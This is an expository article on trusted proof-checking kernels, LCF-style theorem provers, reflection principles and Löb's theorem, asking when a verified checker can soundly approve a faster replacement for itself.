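# Trusted proof-checking kernels and whether a verified reasoning system can safely extend its own inference

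## What a proof-checking kernel is and what it means to extend one

A proof-checking kernel is the small part of a computer proof system that checks every inference, and the correctness of everything the system proves depends on it. The rest of the system, which searches for proofs, stores libraries of earlier results and handles user input, may be large and contain many mistakes. The kernel only compares each step of a finished proof with a short list of permitted steps, and rejects the proof if a step doesn't match. Mathematicians use such systems to check theorems, and engineers use them to check processors, compilers and operating systems.

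The kernel checks formal proofs. Harrison, in *Formal Proof*, describes a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language with a fixed set of steps, usually designed so that a purely mechanical process can verify it. Axioms are formulas that need no proof, and rules of inference specify which formulas may follow from earlier ones. A formal proof is a list of formulas in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and a theorem is the last line of such a list.

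### The logic of "if and only if"

A very small logic is enough to show what extending a kernel involves. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, uses it as a test case. It has letters p, q, r and so on, each standing for some statement, and a single connective ≡, read "if and only if". A formula A ≡ B is true when A and B are both true or both false. Logicians call the system the equivalential calculus. Harrison gives it three axiom schemes, which are patterns where A, B and C may stand for any formulas at all:

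- A ≡ A
- (A ≡ B) ≡ (B ≡ A)
- (A ≡ (B ≡ C)) ≡ ((A ≡ B) ≡ C)

There is one rule, detachment: from A ≡ B together with A, infer B. Five lines prove the formula p ≡ (q ≡ (p ≡ q)):

1. (p ≡ q) ≡ (p ≡ q), by the first scheme, with p ≡ q for A.
2. (p ≡ (q ≡ (p ≡ q))) ≡ ((p ≡ q) ≡ (p ≡ q)), by the third scheme, with p for A, q for B and p ≡ q for C.
3. ((p ≡ (q ≡ (p ≡ q))) ≡ ((p ≡ q) ≡ (p ≡ q))) ≡ (((p ≡ q) ≡ (p ≡ q)) ≡ (p ≡ (q ≡ (p ≡ q)))), by the second scheme, which swaps the two sides of line 2.
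4. ((p ≡ q) ≡ (p ≡ q)) ≡ (p ≡ (q ≡ (p ≡ q))), by detachment from lines 3 and 2.
5. p ≡ (q ≡ (p ≡ q)), by detachment from lines 4 and 1.

A kernel for this logic does very little. At line 2 it matches the formula against a pattern. At line 5 it looks up lines 4 and 1 and confirms that line 4 consists of line 1, then ≡, then line 5. The check does not depend on how anyone came up with line 3.

Counting letters gives the same answer much more quickly. In 1929 the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski pointed out that a formula is provable in this calculus exactly when every letter in it occurs an even number of times (Czakon, 2024, *D-Complete Single Axioms for the Equivalential Calculus*). For example, p ≡ (q ≡ (p ≡ q)) is a theorem because it has two p's and two q's, but p ≡ (q ≡ p) has no proof because it has only one q.

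One half of Leśniewski's observation, that every theorem passes the test, is easy to show. A, B and C each appear twice in each axiom scheme, so every letter in an axiom has an even count. Detachment keeps the counts even, because if every letter has an even count in both A ≡ B and A, subtraction leaves an even count in B. The converse, that every formula passing the test has a proof, is harder to show, but it is needed to replace proofs by counting. *The Completeness Theorem of Equivalential Calculus* (Hafner, 2013) describes how Jan Łukasiewicz, another Polish logician, proved it. He first derived 21 theorems, including some for swapping and regrouping parts of a formula. These make it possible to cancel pairs of the same letter until only a formula as simple as p ≡ p is left. Reversing the steps gives a proof of the original formula.

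### Finding a proof and checking one

Even in this calculus, finding a proof can be vastly harder than checking it. In *Vanquishing the XCB Question*, Wos, Ulrich and Fitelson (2018) asked whether the axiom x ≡ (((x ≡ y) ≡ (z ≡ y)) ≡ z) could generate the whole calculus alone, a question that had been open for a quarter of a century. They used OTTER, an automated prover, and a form of detachment that has substitution built in. One intermediate result was the formula proved in five lines above. OTTER took about 78 hours of processor time to find a 52-step proof of it. The proof that first settled the question had 71 steps. Wos and his colleagues later cut it to 25, and two other programs verified the shorter proof. A reader can confirm the result by checking those 25 steps, without knowing anything about OTTER's search strategies.

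A system that divides the work this way satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who built Automath, a pioneering proof checker. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes the definition from Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, under which a system meets the criterion if a small program can check its proofs independently. The program can stay small even when a proof runs to several megabytes. Paulson also distinguishes the script that a person types, with commands such as "simplify" or "try induction", from the proof object, which is the long low-level construction in the rules of the logic. The independent program checks only the proof object. Somebody who distrusts the prover can therefore write their own checker, and need trust only that checker and the logic.

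Sources differ on whether the provers Isabelle and HOL Light meet the criterion. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Palmskog and colleagues, 2019) counts them as meeting it, although both normally discard each piece of a proof once they have checked it. Paulson treats their design as an alternative to the criterion. The undisputed practical benefit is that the program searching for proofs can be as fast as its makers like and need not be reliable. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, imagine a giant multithreaded C program running on a cluster with graphics processors. If that program makes a bad inference, the checker rejects the proof.

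Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, argues that the checker must be small because the chain of tools checking other tools has to end somewhere. The last tool must be simple enough for people to check by reading its code. A 1991 standard for safety-critical software, which Harrison quotes, suggested that such a checker might fill ten pages.

### What else has to work

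The trusted base is everything that must work for an accepted proof to be correct, and it includes more than the kernel. Ringer and colleagues trace the notion to work on computer security in 1981. Davis and Myreen split the trusted base into layers. The logic has to be sound, and the kernel's source code has to follow it. The compiler and runtime (the software that carries out the program's instructions) have to execute that code as written, and the hardware has to behave as its manual describes.

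The layers differ greatly in size. HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml, while Davis and Myreen put the source distributions of OCaml and Common Lisp systems at roughly 15 to 50 megabytes. So most of the code HOL Light users rely on is outside the kernel. A second checker written in another language helps guard against bugs, because it is unlikely to share those of the first checker or its compiler. But it doesn't protect against a fault in the logic, which both checkers implement.

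None of this catches a theorem that means something other than what its author intended, either. Paulson considers wrong definitions and theorem statements the most important remaining worry, and he complains in particular about security proofs whose models seem chosen to favour the desired result.

A logic is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true in the intended interpretation. Gottlob Frege's system, meant as a foundation for mathematics, was inconsistent because it allowed a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The "if and only if" logic has no sign for "not", so a contradiction cannot be written in it. Consistency for such a logic is usually defined as having at least one formula with no proof. The single letter p is such a formula, because it occurs once and every letter in a provable formula occurs an even number of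 times.

Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. Suppose a programmer adds the counting test to the kernel but mistakenly counts all the letters together instead of each one separately. The altered kernel accepts p ≡ q, which contains two letters and is false whenever p is true and q is false, so the system is unsound. But detachment can never lead from formulas with an even total to one with an odd total, so the single letter p still has no proof, and the system is consistent in the weak sense that this logic permits. A user who relied on an absurdity to reveal the mistake might not discover it for a long time.

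### Three ways to gain the counting test

Anyone who uses the five-line style of proof for long will want the counting test. Harrison distinguishes three ways of extending a prover, any of which can add this test.

**Add it on trust.** The supplier of the prover writes the test into the kernel as a new primitive rule. If the code is right, the extension is conservative, meaning that it proves no new theorems in the old language, since every formula with even counts already had a proof. If the code contains the slip described above, p ≡ q becomes a theorem and the extension is not conservative, but nothing in the kernel will reveal the difference. Harrison observes that suppliers are always tempted by one more "obviously sound" addition, and that many of these have proved unsound. The trouble is worse if users add their own rules, because a claim to have proved something with the system no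 longer has a definite meaning. Harrison does not call the policy disreputable, though. A prover used mainly to find errors in hardware designs may find more of them, sooner, with a few fast, unverified rules.

The letter-counting test can be programmed as a **derived rule**, a larger inference step that a program carries out by applying primitive rules. The program would count the letters, then follow Łukasiewicz's recipe to give the kernel a complete proof from the three schemes and detachment. The kernel does not change, and nobody has to prove the program correct. A faulty version that counted all the letters together would try to prove p ≡ q and fail, which would waste some time but produce no false theorem. Provers in the tradition of LCF, a system from the 1970s, enforce this by making the primitive rules the only operations that can create a theorem. The drawback is that the machine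 must go through every step each time the rule is used.

**Prove it correct, then install it.** The user proves, inside a system the kernel already checks, that every formula with even counts has a proof. From then on the system counts and skips the steps. The "if and only if" logic cannot do this for itself, since it has no means of talking about formulas or numbers. A richer system can, by giving each formula S a code number ⌜S⌝ and proving

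Even(⌜S⌝) ⇒ Pr(⌜S⌝)

where Even expresses the counting test and Pr says that the formula with that code has a proof. Ringer and colleagues present a related miniature from Barendregt. Take the formula p ≡ (p ≡ (p ≡ …)) with ten p's. Writing out its proof is tedious and produces a large proof object. Instead one proves by induction, once, that every such chain with 2n letters is a theorem, and then needs only the arithmetic fact that ten is twice five.

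The theorem about Even and Pr establishes only that S has a proof, but the user wants S itself. Installing the test lets the system conclude S from "S has a proof" without producing the proof. Harrison shows that this is a conservative extension provided that the system that proved the theorem is 1-consistent, meaning that whenever it proves a statement of the form "there is a number passing this mechanical test", the statement is true. "S has a proof" has this form because it asserts that some number codes a proof of S. So if a 1-consistent system proves "S has a proof", the proof exists and S was already a theorem.

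The safety of such an installation therefore depends partly on that condition. The condition raises little concern for the counting test, because there a strong system proves something about a much weaker one. Davis and Myreen's prover, Milawa, goes further and replaces its own proof checker with more powerful ones, each time after the old checker has accepted a proof that the new one is sound. Such a system cannot in general justify the step from "S is provable" to S by its own means, because by Löb's theorem it can prove "if S is provable, then S" only when it can already prove S. A more practical worry is that a soundness theorem is about a mathematical function, whereas the machine runs a program in Lisp or ML. Harrison found in 1995 that every existing system had moved from one to the other without complete formal justification.

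The other question is whether installing a rule yields anything except speed. By definition, a conservative extension proves nothing new, and in the "if and only if" logic even the speedup is modest. Hafner reports that the number of proof steps need only grow in proportion to the length of the formula, and *Equivalential Formula* (Hafner 2016) gives a lower bound of the same order, so a derived rule is never hopelessly slower than an installed one. Harrison doubted that practical work would supply many examples where the gap was much wider, but grants that richer logics have provable sentences whose every proof is too long for any machine to write out. If an installed rule lets the system prove one of those sentences, it may have added more than speed.

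## What a system can prove about its own proofs

Installing the counting test depended on inferring S from "S has a proof". Löb's theorem restricts how far a system can justify this inference for itself, so it limits every scheme in which a checker approves its own replacement.

### Turning proofs into numbers

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a fairly simple theory of whole numbers can reason about its own proofs. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, along with the principle of induction. Lists of formulas get code numbers just as single formulas do, so a proof is a number too. Checking a proof is mechanical, and a formula of arithmetic, Proof(p, s), can therefore express that p codes a proof of the formula with code s. The provability predicate asserts that there is such a number:

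Pr(⌜S⌝) means: for some number p, Proof(p, ⌜S⌝)

Logicians shorten Pr(⌜S⌝) to □S. They write ⊥ for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ ("there is no proof of ⊥") means that the system is consistent.

In 1955 Martin Löb picked out three properties of □ that do most of the work in this subject. They replaced a list that Paul Bernays had drawn up for one particular proof, as Matthews (1992) recounts in *Reflection in Logical Systems*. Logicians call them the derivability conditions:

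1. If the system proves A, then it proves □A.
2. The system proves □(A ⇒ B) ⇒ (□A ⇒ □B).
3. The system proves □A ⇒ □□A.

Condition 1 holds because a proof of A has a code number n, and confirming Proof(n, ⌜A⌝) is a finite calculation that can be done within arithmetic. Condition 2 holds because a proof of A ⇒ B, followed by a proof of A and a detachment step, is a proof of B. Condition 3 is condition 1 proved inside the system, which takes more work.

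The three conditions do not imply the converse of condition 1, that the system proves A whenever it proves □A. To derive the converse, Harrison also assumes 1-consistency, as with the counting test.

### Löb's theorem

The three conditions are enough to prove Löb's theorem, that the system proves □S ⇒ S only when it already proves S.

The argument needs a sentence that refers to its own provability. The diagonal lemma, which Matthews credits to Rudolf Carnap, supplies one. For any formula with one free variable, there is a sentence B that is provably equivalent to the claim that the formula holds of B's own code number. With the formula "if x codes a provable sentence, then S", the lemma gives a sentence L such that the system proves L ≡ (□L ⇒ S). Now suppose the system also proves □S ⇒ S. It then proves each of these lines:

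1. L ⇒ (□L ⇒ S), one half of the equivalence.
2. □(L ⇒ (□L ⇒ S)), from line 1 by condition 1.
3. □L ⇒ □(□L ⇒ S), from line 2 by condition 2.
4. □(□L ⇒ S) ⇒ (□□L ⇒ □S), by condition 2.
5. □L ⇒ (□□L ⇒ □S), from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L ⇒ □□L, by condition 3.
7. □L ⇒ □S, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □S ⇒ S, the assumption.
9. □L ⇒ S, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from line 9 and the other half of the equivalence.
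11. □L, from line 10 by condition 1.
12. S, from lines 9 and 11.

Harrison compares the argument to a joke proof that Santa Claus exists, which starts from the sentence "if this statement is true then Santa Claus exists". The joke came after the argument, since a referee of Löb's paper suggested it.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when S is ⊥. The implication □⊥ ⇒ ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that the system is consistent. If the system proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

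The obstacle also appears in the correspondence between proofs and programs that many modern provers use. Matthews reads a principle of the form □S ⇒ S as an interpreter, a program that takes the code of another program and runs it. According to the nLab entry *Löb's theorem*, if the theorem holds for a programming language in which every program halts, nobody can write that language's interpreter in the language itself.

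The theorem still allows a system to prove a good deal about its own proofs. *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* (Artemov 1999) shows that for any particular number t and sentence S, the system proves "if t codes a proof of S, then S". Running the proof checker on t determines which of two cases applies. If t is a proof of S, then S is a theorem and the implication follows. If it isn't, the system can prove that it isn't, and the implication holds because its "if" part is false. Peano arithmetic can also prove "if S follows from these axioms, then S" for any fixed finite selection of its own axioms. It cannot prove the general statement about an unspecified proof from any of its axioms, even though every actual proof uses only finitely many of them.

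An apparent loophole in Gödel's theorem comes from the definition of proof that J. Barkley Rosser introduced in 1936, under which p counts as a proof of S only if no number up to p codes a proof of "not S". For a consistent system, this doesn't change which sentences have proofs, but it lets the system prove that ⊥ has none. The system has a proof of "not ⊥" with some code number n, which rules out every supposed proof of ⊥ from n upwards, and it can check the finitely many smaller numbers one by one. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because Rosser's proof predicate fails at least one of the derivability conditions. Nor is it evidence that the system is safe, since the same argument would work if the system had a contradiction whose shortest proof was very long. A claim that a checker has "proved its own consistency" therefore means little unless one knows how the claim describes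 the checker.

### Adding trust as axioms or as a rule

Since the system cannot prove □S ⇒ S in general, someone who trusts it might add the reflection schema, which contains this implication as an axiom for each sentence S. This makes a consistent theory stronger, because the case S = ⊥ states the old theory's consistency, which the old theory couldn't prove. But □ in the new axioms still refers to proofs in the old theory. The new theory cannot prove its own consistency either, unless it is inconsistent, so proving that statement requires extending the theory again.

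In 1939, Alan Turing investigated how far such layers can go. He started with Peano arithmetic, added the statement that it is consistent, then added the statement that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on. He then pooled the axioms from all the finite stages into a single theory and repeated the process, continuing through the ordinals, which mathematicians use to count past infinity. Together, these stages prove every true sentence of the form "every number passes this mechanical test", such as Fermat's Last Theorem.

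Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that repeatedly adding the reflection schema and repeatedly adding the consistency statement produce progressions of equal power, refuting Turing's guess that the reflection schema would give more. A stronger schema, called uniform reflection, does give more. For each formula A with a free variable, it adds the axiom "for every n, if A(n) has a proof, then A(n)", and its progression eventually proves every true sentence of number theory. Matthews notes that a single use of uniform reflection is enough to get from primitive recursive arithmetic, a much weaker theory of numbers, to Peano arithmetic.

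These results don't provide a method for discovering all arithmetical truths. At the infinite stages, a program has to list the axioms, and different programs for the same stage can give different theories. Turing's proof uses this freedom to settle a given statement by constructing a program that describes a genuine stage only if the statement is true. One would therefore have to know already that the statement is true to know that the program describes a genuine stage.

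The reflection rule is weaker than the schema. It allows the system to conclude S only after it has proved □S, whereas the schema also supports hypothetical arguments ("suppose ⊥ had a proof; then ⊥ would be true; so it has no proof"). If the system is 1-consistent, the rule adds no theorems. In any proof that uses the rule, the steps before its first use form an ordinary proof of □S. By 1-consistency □S is true, so S has an ordinary proof, which can replace that use of the rule. Each later use can then be replaced in order in the same way.

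Suppose a system may adopt a new rule "from A infer B" once it has proved □A ⇒ □B. Artemov proves that such additions never create new theorems exactly when the reflection rule, which infers S from □S, creates none. One direction is almost immediate. If the system proves □S, then it also proves □A ⇒ □S for any theorem A, so it may install the rule "from A infer S" and derive S, just as the reflection rule would allow.

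The system cannot prove that this policy is safe for itself. It would have to prove □□⊥ ⇒ □⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove □⊥, the statement that it is inconsistent. A 1-consistent system never proves □⊥. We can add the safety of the rule as a new axiom, but the axiom is strong. Together with the consistency statement ¬□⊥, it implies ¬□□⊥, which is equivalent to the consistency of the system with ¬□⊥ added, the next stage in Turing's progression. Repeating the step gives all of Turing's finite stages.

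### The tower of provability predicates

The predicate □ describes only proofs by the original rules, so reasoning about proofs that use the reflection rule requires a second predicate, □′. The system can then prove □′□S ⇒ □′S, because the reflection rule allows the step from □S to S. But going from □′S to S requires another new rule, and describing proofs that use that rule requires a third predicate, □″. Harrison explains why no single predicate can cover all these proofs. If □ covered every use of the rule, including uses on □ itself, the system would prove □□S ⇒ □S for every S. This has the form □A ⇒ A, with □S in place of A, so by Löb's theorem the system would prove □S. The rule would then give S, and since S was arbitrary, the system would be inconsistent.

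Researchers on Nuprl, a prover for constructive mathematics, tried two ways of organising the tower. In 1986 Knoblock and Constable proposed an infinite sequence of logics, with a reflection rule connecting provability as formalised at one level to the logic below it. In 1990 Allen, Constable, Howe and Aitken kept a single logic, numbered every use of the rule, and required any uses nested inside it to carry smaller numbers. With this restriction the rule is conservative, but the system cannot prove as much. Harrison wrote in 1995 that he knew of no practical application of either scheme.

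Artemov considers the tower a serious drawback. He says the natural theory for justifying all its levels proves every true sentence of the form "every number passes this test", and no program could list that theory's theorems. This seems to overstate what a user has to accept. Someone who believes that the original system is 1-consistent already knows that the reflection rule adds no theorems, so the system with the rule is also 1-consistent. The same reasoning then applies in turn to the rules for □′ and □″. Assuming that the original system is 1-consistent is therefore enough for every finite level, although the system can't prove that assumption itself.

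### Two tests for a new checker

Suppose a checker is in use and somebody offers a faster one. Let Old(S) mean that the old checker accepts some proof of S, and New(S) that the new checker accepts something as a proof of S. The old checker must approve the change, and it could require either of two obvious things.

The **soundness test** admits the new checker if the old one proves New(S) ⇒ S for every sentence S. This policy is very safe because the new checker can then accept only sentences that the old one could already prove. If the new checker accepts S, the acceptance is a finite calculation, so the old system can prove New(S), and S follows. The argument doesn't assume that the old system is consistent.

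But the new checker must be strictly weaker than the old one. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to ¬New(G), "the new checker never accepts G". If the soundness test has succeeded, the old system proves New(G) ⇒ G. Since G implies ¬New(G), New(G) implies its own negation, so the old system proves ¬New(G) and therefore G. If the new checker accepted G, the old system would also prove New(G) and contradict itself. So if the old system is consistent, it proves G but the new one doesn't. Even an exact copy of the old checker therefore fails the test. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

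A system could start with Peano arithmetic plus a million reflection schemas, each asserting the soundness of everything below it. Each replacement would then have one fewer schema than the system it replaced. A million replacements might well be enough in practice, but each version would prove less than the one before, which is odd for self-improvement.

Checkers that prove each other sound in a circle run into the same problem as a checker that proves itself sound. Suppose checker A proves B sound and B proves C sound. For any sentence S, B accepts a proof of "if C accepts S, then S". A can verify that B accepts this proof, and A has proved that whatever B accepts is true, so A also proves "if C accepts S, then S". This means A proves C sound, and B can be removed from the circle. Repeating this step shows that A proves its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem A then proves every sentence.

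The **simulation test**, proposed on an online forum for AI alignment research, avoids the loss of strength. It requires the old checker to prove New(S) ⇒ Old(S) for all S, so that whatever the new checker accepts has a proof in the old one. An exact copy passes easily, and so does the letter-counting test. Milawa, the prover that replaces its own checker, uses a version of this idea. The test rejects some harmless programs. For example, a new checker might behave exactly like the old one unless a certain computation halts, in which case it accepts everything. If the computation never halts but the old system cannot prove this, the new checker fails the test, although the two accept exactly the same proofs. A checker that rejects every proof passes, so a cautious user keeps the old checker alongside the new one.

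The simulation test is safe if the old system is 1-consistent. Suppose the new checker accepts S. The old system can confirm the checker's calculation, so it proves New(S), and with the simulation result it proves Old(S). By 1-consistency, Old(S) is true, which means the old system proves S.

This also works for a chain of replacements. Suppose a second checker, admitted in this way, accepts a proof that everything a third checker accepts has a proof in the second. The original system proves whatever the second checker accepts, so it proves this result too. It has already proved that the second checker's theorems have proofs in the original, so it can combine the two results into a direct simulation proof for the third. This holds for any number of replacements and assumes only that the original system is 1-consistent. But each proof must refer to a definite earlier checker. If it referred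 to "whatever this system will ever accept", including through future upgrades, the contradiction from the tower of predicates would return.

### A consistent system that approves any checker

The forum proposal dismisses the case in which the original checker is unsound, because such a checker could already prove anything and so an upgrade can do no further harm. This is true of an inconsistent system, but an unsound one may be consistent. Artemov gives the standard example of a theory for which the reflection rule fails, and that theory is also a counterexample here.

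Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, which is consistent, gives a theory T. T is also consistent. If it were not, Peano arithmetic could refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. But T proves that Peano arithmetic has a proof of ⊥. T also proves that every proof in Peano arithmetic is a proof in T, so it proves that T has a proof of ⊥. Since everything follows from ⊥, T proves Old(S) for every sentence S, where Old now means provability in T.

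The simulation test is now useless. T proves Old(S) for every S, so it also proves New(S) ⇒ Old(S) for any new checker, even one that accepts a blank page as a proof of 0 = 1. Requiring the implication in both directions, so that the two checkers accept the same sentences, does not help here, because T also proves that the blank-page checker accepts every sentence. The soundness test would have rejected this checker, because it requires T to prove New(⊥) ⇒ ⊥. Since T proves New(⊥), it would then also prove ⊥, which is impossible because T is consistent.

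Before such an upgrade, T is reliable for many verification tasks despite its false axiom. Everything it proves of the form "no input makes this program fail" is true. If some input did make the program fail, T could also prove that failure by working through the program's run on that input, and T would be inconsistent. The upgrade makes T worthless for these tasks.

Nobody would choose T as a foundation, and mathematicians who think the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the whole numbers already think that Peano arithmetic is 1-consistent. The more realistic danger is that somebody adds an axiom for convenience, such as a false claim that a certain search eventually succeeds. Such an axiom can destroy 1-consistency while leaving the system consistent, in which case the user will never find a contradiction that reveals the problem.

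Artemov's remedy is to require a translation into the old rules, not just a proof that old proofs exist. The user must supply a program f and prove that, whenever y is a proof of the premises of a new rule, f(y) is a proof of its conclusion by the old rules. The same requirement can apply to an entire checker. The blank-page checker then fails even in T, because f would have to produce a proof of 0 = 1 from T's axioms, and there isn't one. If f(y) were not a proof, the old system could prove this by checking it, which would contradict what it had proved about f. So either the translation works or the old system was already inconsistent, in which case the forum's remark is correct. Nobody has to run f in daily use, so the new checker keeps its speed.

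Artemov's definition requires f to halt on every input. A user who relies on the old system's own proof that f halts is again assuming something close to 1-consistency, because such a proof can be wrong. For example, T proves that a program searching for a proof of 0 = 1 will eventually find one, but the program runs forever. Restricting f to programs whose loops have limits fixed in advance removes the problem.

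*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a similar discipline to programs that change the interpreter running them. Each change must come with a proof, checked by the kernel of the Lean prover, that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one. One permitted change makes a number in front of other numbers act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The kernel rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A person or a language model may propose changes, and even the policy for admitting them can change, with approval from one level up. But the kernel is independent of the system being modified, so the design does not require it to approve its own successor. Amin lists the proof theory of iterated reflection among the open questions for such systems.

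## LCF and HOL: new inference by programming, with a fixed kernel

A prover that keeps the same kernel never has to approve a successor, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, designed a prover of this kind at Edinburgh in the 1970s. Users could add any proof procedure they could program, and the kernel checked every inference those procedures made.

Milner had built an earlier proof checker at Stanford in 1972 for Dana Scott's Logic of Computable Functions, from which LCF takes its name. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes two problems with it. Users could not easily extend its list of proof commands, and it stored every proof in full on a machine with about one megabyte of memory. For the Edinburgh system, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early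 steps to make room for later ones. Discarding proofs is safe only if nothing can become a theorem without a proof.

### Theorems as a data type

Milner and his colleagues designed a programming language, ML, to enforce this. Every value in ML has a type, such as "number" or "formula". "Theorem" is an abstract type, which means any program may inspect a theorem but only the kernel's functions can create one. A kernel for the "if and only if" logic would supply four such functions, one for each axiom scheme and one for detachment. The function axiom1(A) returns the theorem A ≡ A. The function detach(t, u) takes two theorems and returns the theorem that follows by detachment, or fails if the rule doesn't apply.

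A program can build the formula p ≡ q, but no function turns a formula into a theorem. If a programmer supplies a formula where detach needs a theorem, ML's type checker rejects the program. As a result, "all values of type thm must be theorems" (preface to the 1979 book on Edinburgh LCF, quoted in Paulson, 2012, *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*).

People usually prefer to work backwards from the statement they want to prove. Milner's tactics are programs for doing this. A tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals, along with a function called a validation, which turns theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. For the goal "A and B", a tactic might return the subgoals A and B, with a validation that joins the two theorems. If a faulty tactic returned only A, the user could prove A, but the validation would then fail because it had no theorem B. Gordon (2015), in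 *Tactics for mechanized reasoning*, quotes Milner's remark that users may write tactics freely, "even invalid ones", and still cannot produce a false theorem.

Gordon created HOL in the 1980s by adapting LCF to higher-order logic, in which variables can stand for functions and properties as well as individual objects. Along the way, two built-in rules turned out to be derivable. Edinburgh LCF had a large simplifier as a primitive, and Paulson rewrote it as a derived rule. Gordon's first tool for reasoning about hardware included a law about combining components as an extra axiom scheme. A colleague showed him how to express the hardware in ordinary predicate calculus, where the law followed from the standard rules.

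### Rewriting, step by step

Rewriting replaces part of a formula with something equal to it. Suppose a user has the theorem Even((n + 0) × 2) and wants to simplify it with the equation x + 0 = x.

The rewriting program first takes the formula apart, from the outside in, looking for a piece of the form "something + 0". HOL keeps its equations in an index, so the program doesn't have to try thousands of them one by one. This search creates no theorems and needs no help from the kernel. Once it has found n + 0, the program calls the kernel to build a proof:

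1. x + 0 = x, an earlier theorem.
2. n + 0 = n, from line 1 by substituting n for x.
3. (n + 0) × 2 = n × 2, from line 2, because equal inputs give equal outputs.
4. Even((n + 0) × 2) = Even(n × 2), from line 3 for the same reason.
5. Even((n + 0) × 2), the user's theorem.
6. Even(n × 2), from lines 4 and 5.

Line 6 is detachment again, since "=" between two statements means "if and only if". Lines 3 and 4 each stand for a few primitive steps. Harrison found that the search seemed to take most of the time, especially with many equations, and that the inferences took little longer than splicing the new piece into the formula directly.

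Suppose a bug makes the search treat n × 0 as a match for x + 0, and the user's theorem is Even((n × 0) × 2). A program that edited formulas directly would replace n × 0 with n, and might turn a true statement into a false one. In HOL, substituting n for x in line 1 still gives n + 0 = n. Line 4 is then an equation about n + 0, so its left side doesn't match the user's theorem and the last step fails. Some other bug might make the program run forever or return a theorem the user didn't want, but that theorem would still follow from the axioms.

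Nobody has to prove the rewriting program correct, because the kernel checks its work each time it runs. Arthan (1991), who worked on a commercial version of HOL at the British company ICL, explained in *On Formal Specification of a Proof Tool* that this lets an automatic proof procedure move from research into industrial use with no more verification than any other software engineering tool needs.

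### Where the guarantee has failed

The guarantee depends on the kernel, which in HOL also includes rules for defining new constants. Gordon recounts that the first versions of these rules seemed "obviously correct" until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that a definition could make the system inconsistent. The problem came from definitions that mention a type on the right-hand side but not on the left. For example, the statement "any two objects of type α are equal", where α can be any type, is true if α has one member and false if it has two. If a user defines c as this statement, c equals "true" for one choice of α and "false" for another. Extra conditions on definitions fixed the problem, and Andrew Pitts then gave informal proofs that the rules could not introduce an inconsistency.

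ML's types can have loopholes too. HOL Light, Harrison's compact version of HOL, runs in OCaml, a relative of ML. *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (2018) mentions that a user could replace T (true) with F (false) using an OCaml function for altering text strings. This is unlikely to happen by accident. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that experts consider a false theorem in HOL Light extremely unlikely unless, for example, somebody deliberately hacks the system. That is reassuring when the person supplying the proof is honest.

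### "No really new inference rule"

Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz objected in 1979 that an LCF program could use only "a fixed combination of existing rules of inference", so that "no really new inference rule can be adjoined". But the combination isn't fixed, because an ML program can examine a formula and choose between quite different algorithms, as Harrison (1996) points out in *Extensibility and LCF*. The second claim is true in that every derived rule eventually reduces to primitive steps, though for a conservative rule the objection can only be about efficiency.

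Davis and Schwartz claimed that a suitable algebra rule would reduce the "difficulty" of any algebraic identity to 1. Harrison (1996), in *Metatheory and reflection*, replies that this single step may require a lot of computation. For example, to prove that n numbers have the same sum when added in a different order, the installed rule has to confirm that the same terms appear on both sides, which takes time proportional to at least n log n. A carefully written derived rule also takes time proportional to n log n, so the installed rule may be faster by some constant factor, but its advantage does not grow with n.

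A better candidate for a "really new" rule is one that needs the proofs of its premises as well as their statements. In some logics, the natural way to get from "q follows from the assumption p" to "p implies q" is to transform the whole proof of q, line by line. An LCF system has already discarded that proof. HOL has a rule for this step, and Harrison saw no relevant examples in HOL or other reasonable logics. If one were found, the system could store its proofs, although he was unsure whether transforming them would be practical.

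By the 1990s, the usual complaint about this approach was that it was slow. Alessandro Armando and two colleagues wrote that forcing every procedure to use the basic rules was often "both unnatural and ineffective", and others thought HOL was too slow for large software proofs. Harrison collected these criticisms in 1995 and found that neither theory nor case studies supported them. In his experience, users spent most of their time thinking about how to prove something, so a faster prover would not have helped them much.

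He also argued that many slow procedures spend most of their time searching, and the kernel only has to check the finished proof. The search can take place in a different program. Harrison and Laurent Théry used Maple, a computer algebra system, to factorise expressions and find integrals, and then had HOL check the answers. Checking is much easier, since it only requires multiplying the factors or differentiating the integral.

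Other procedures repeat an argument that can instead be proved once as a general theorem. One of Harrison's procedures must show that several polynomials are positive everywhere between two points. He proved that the polynomials in any finite list are all positive there exactly when they are all positive at the midpoint and none of them is zero between the points. The procedure then only has to substitute particular polynomials into the theorem. This has much the same effect as adding a rule of inference, without changing the kernel.

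Harrison expected a constant-factor slowdown in most of the remaining cases. Higher-order logic contains a simple programming language, so a procedure can run inside the logic, with primitive inferences as its computing steps.

### Binary decision diagrams

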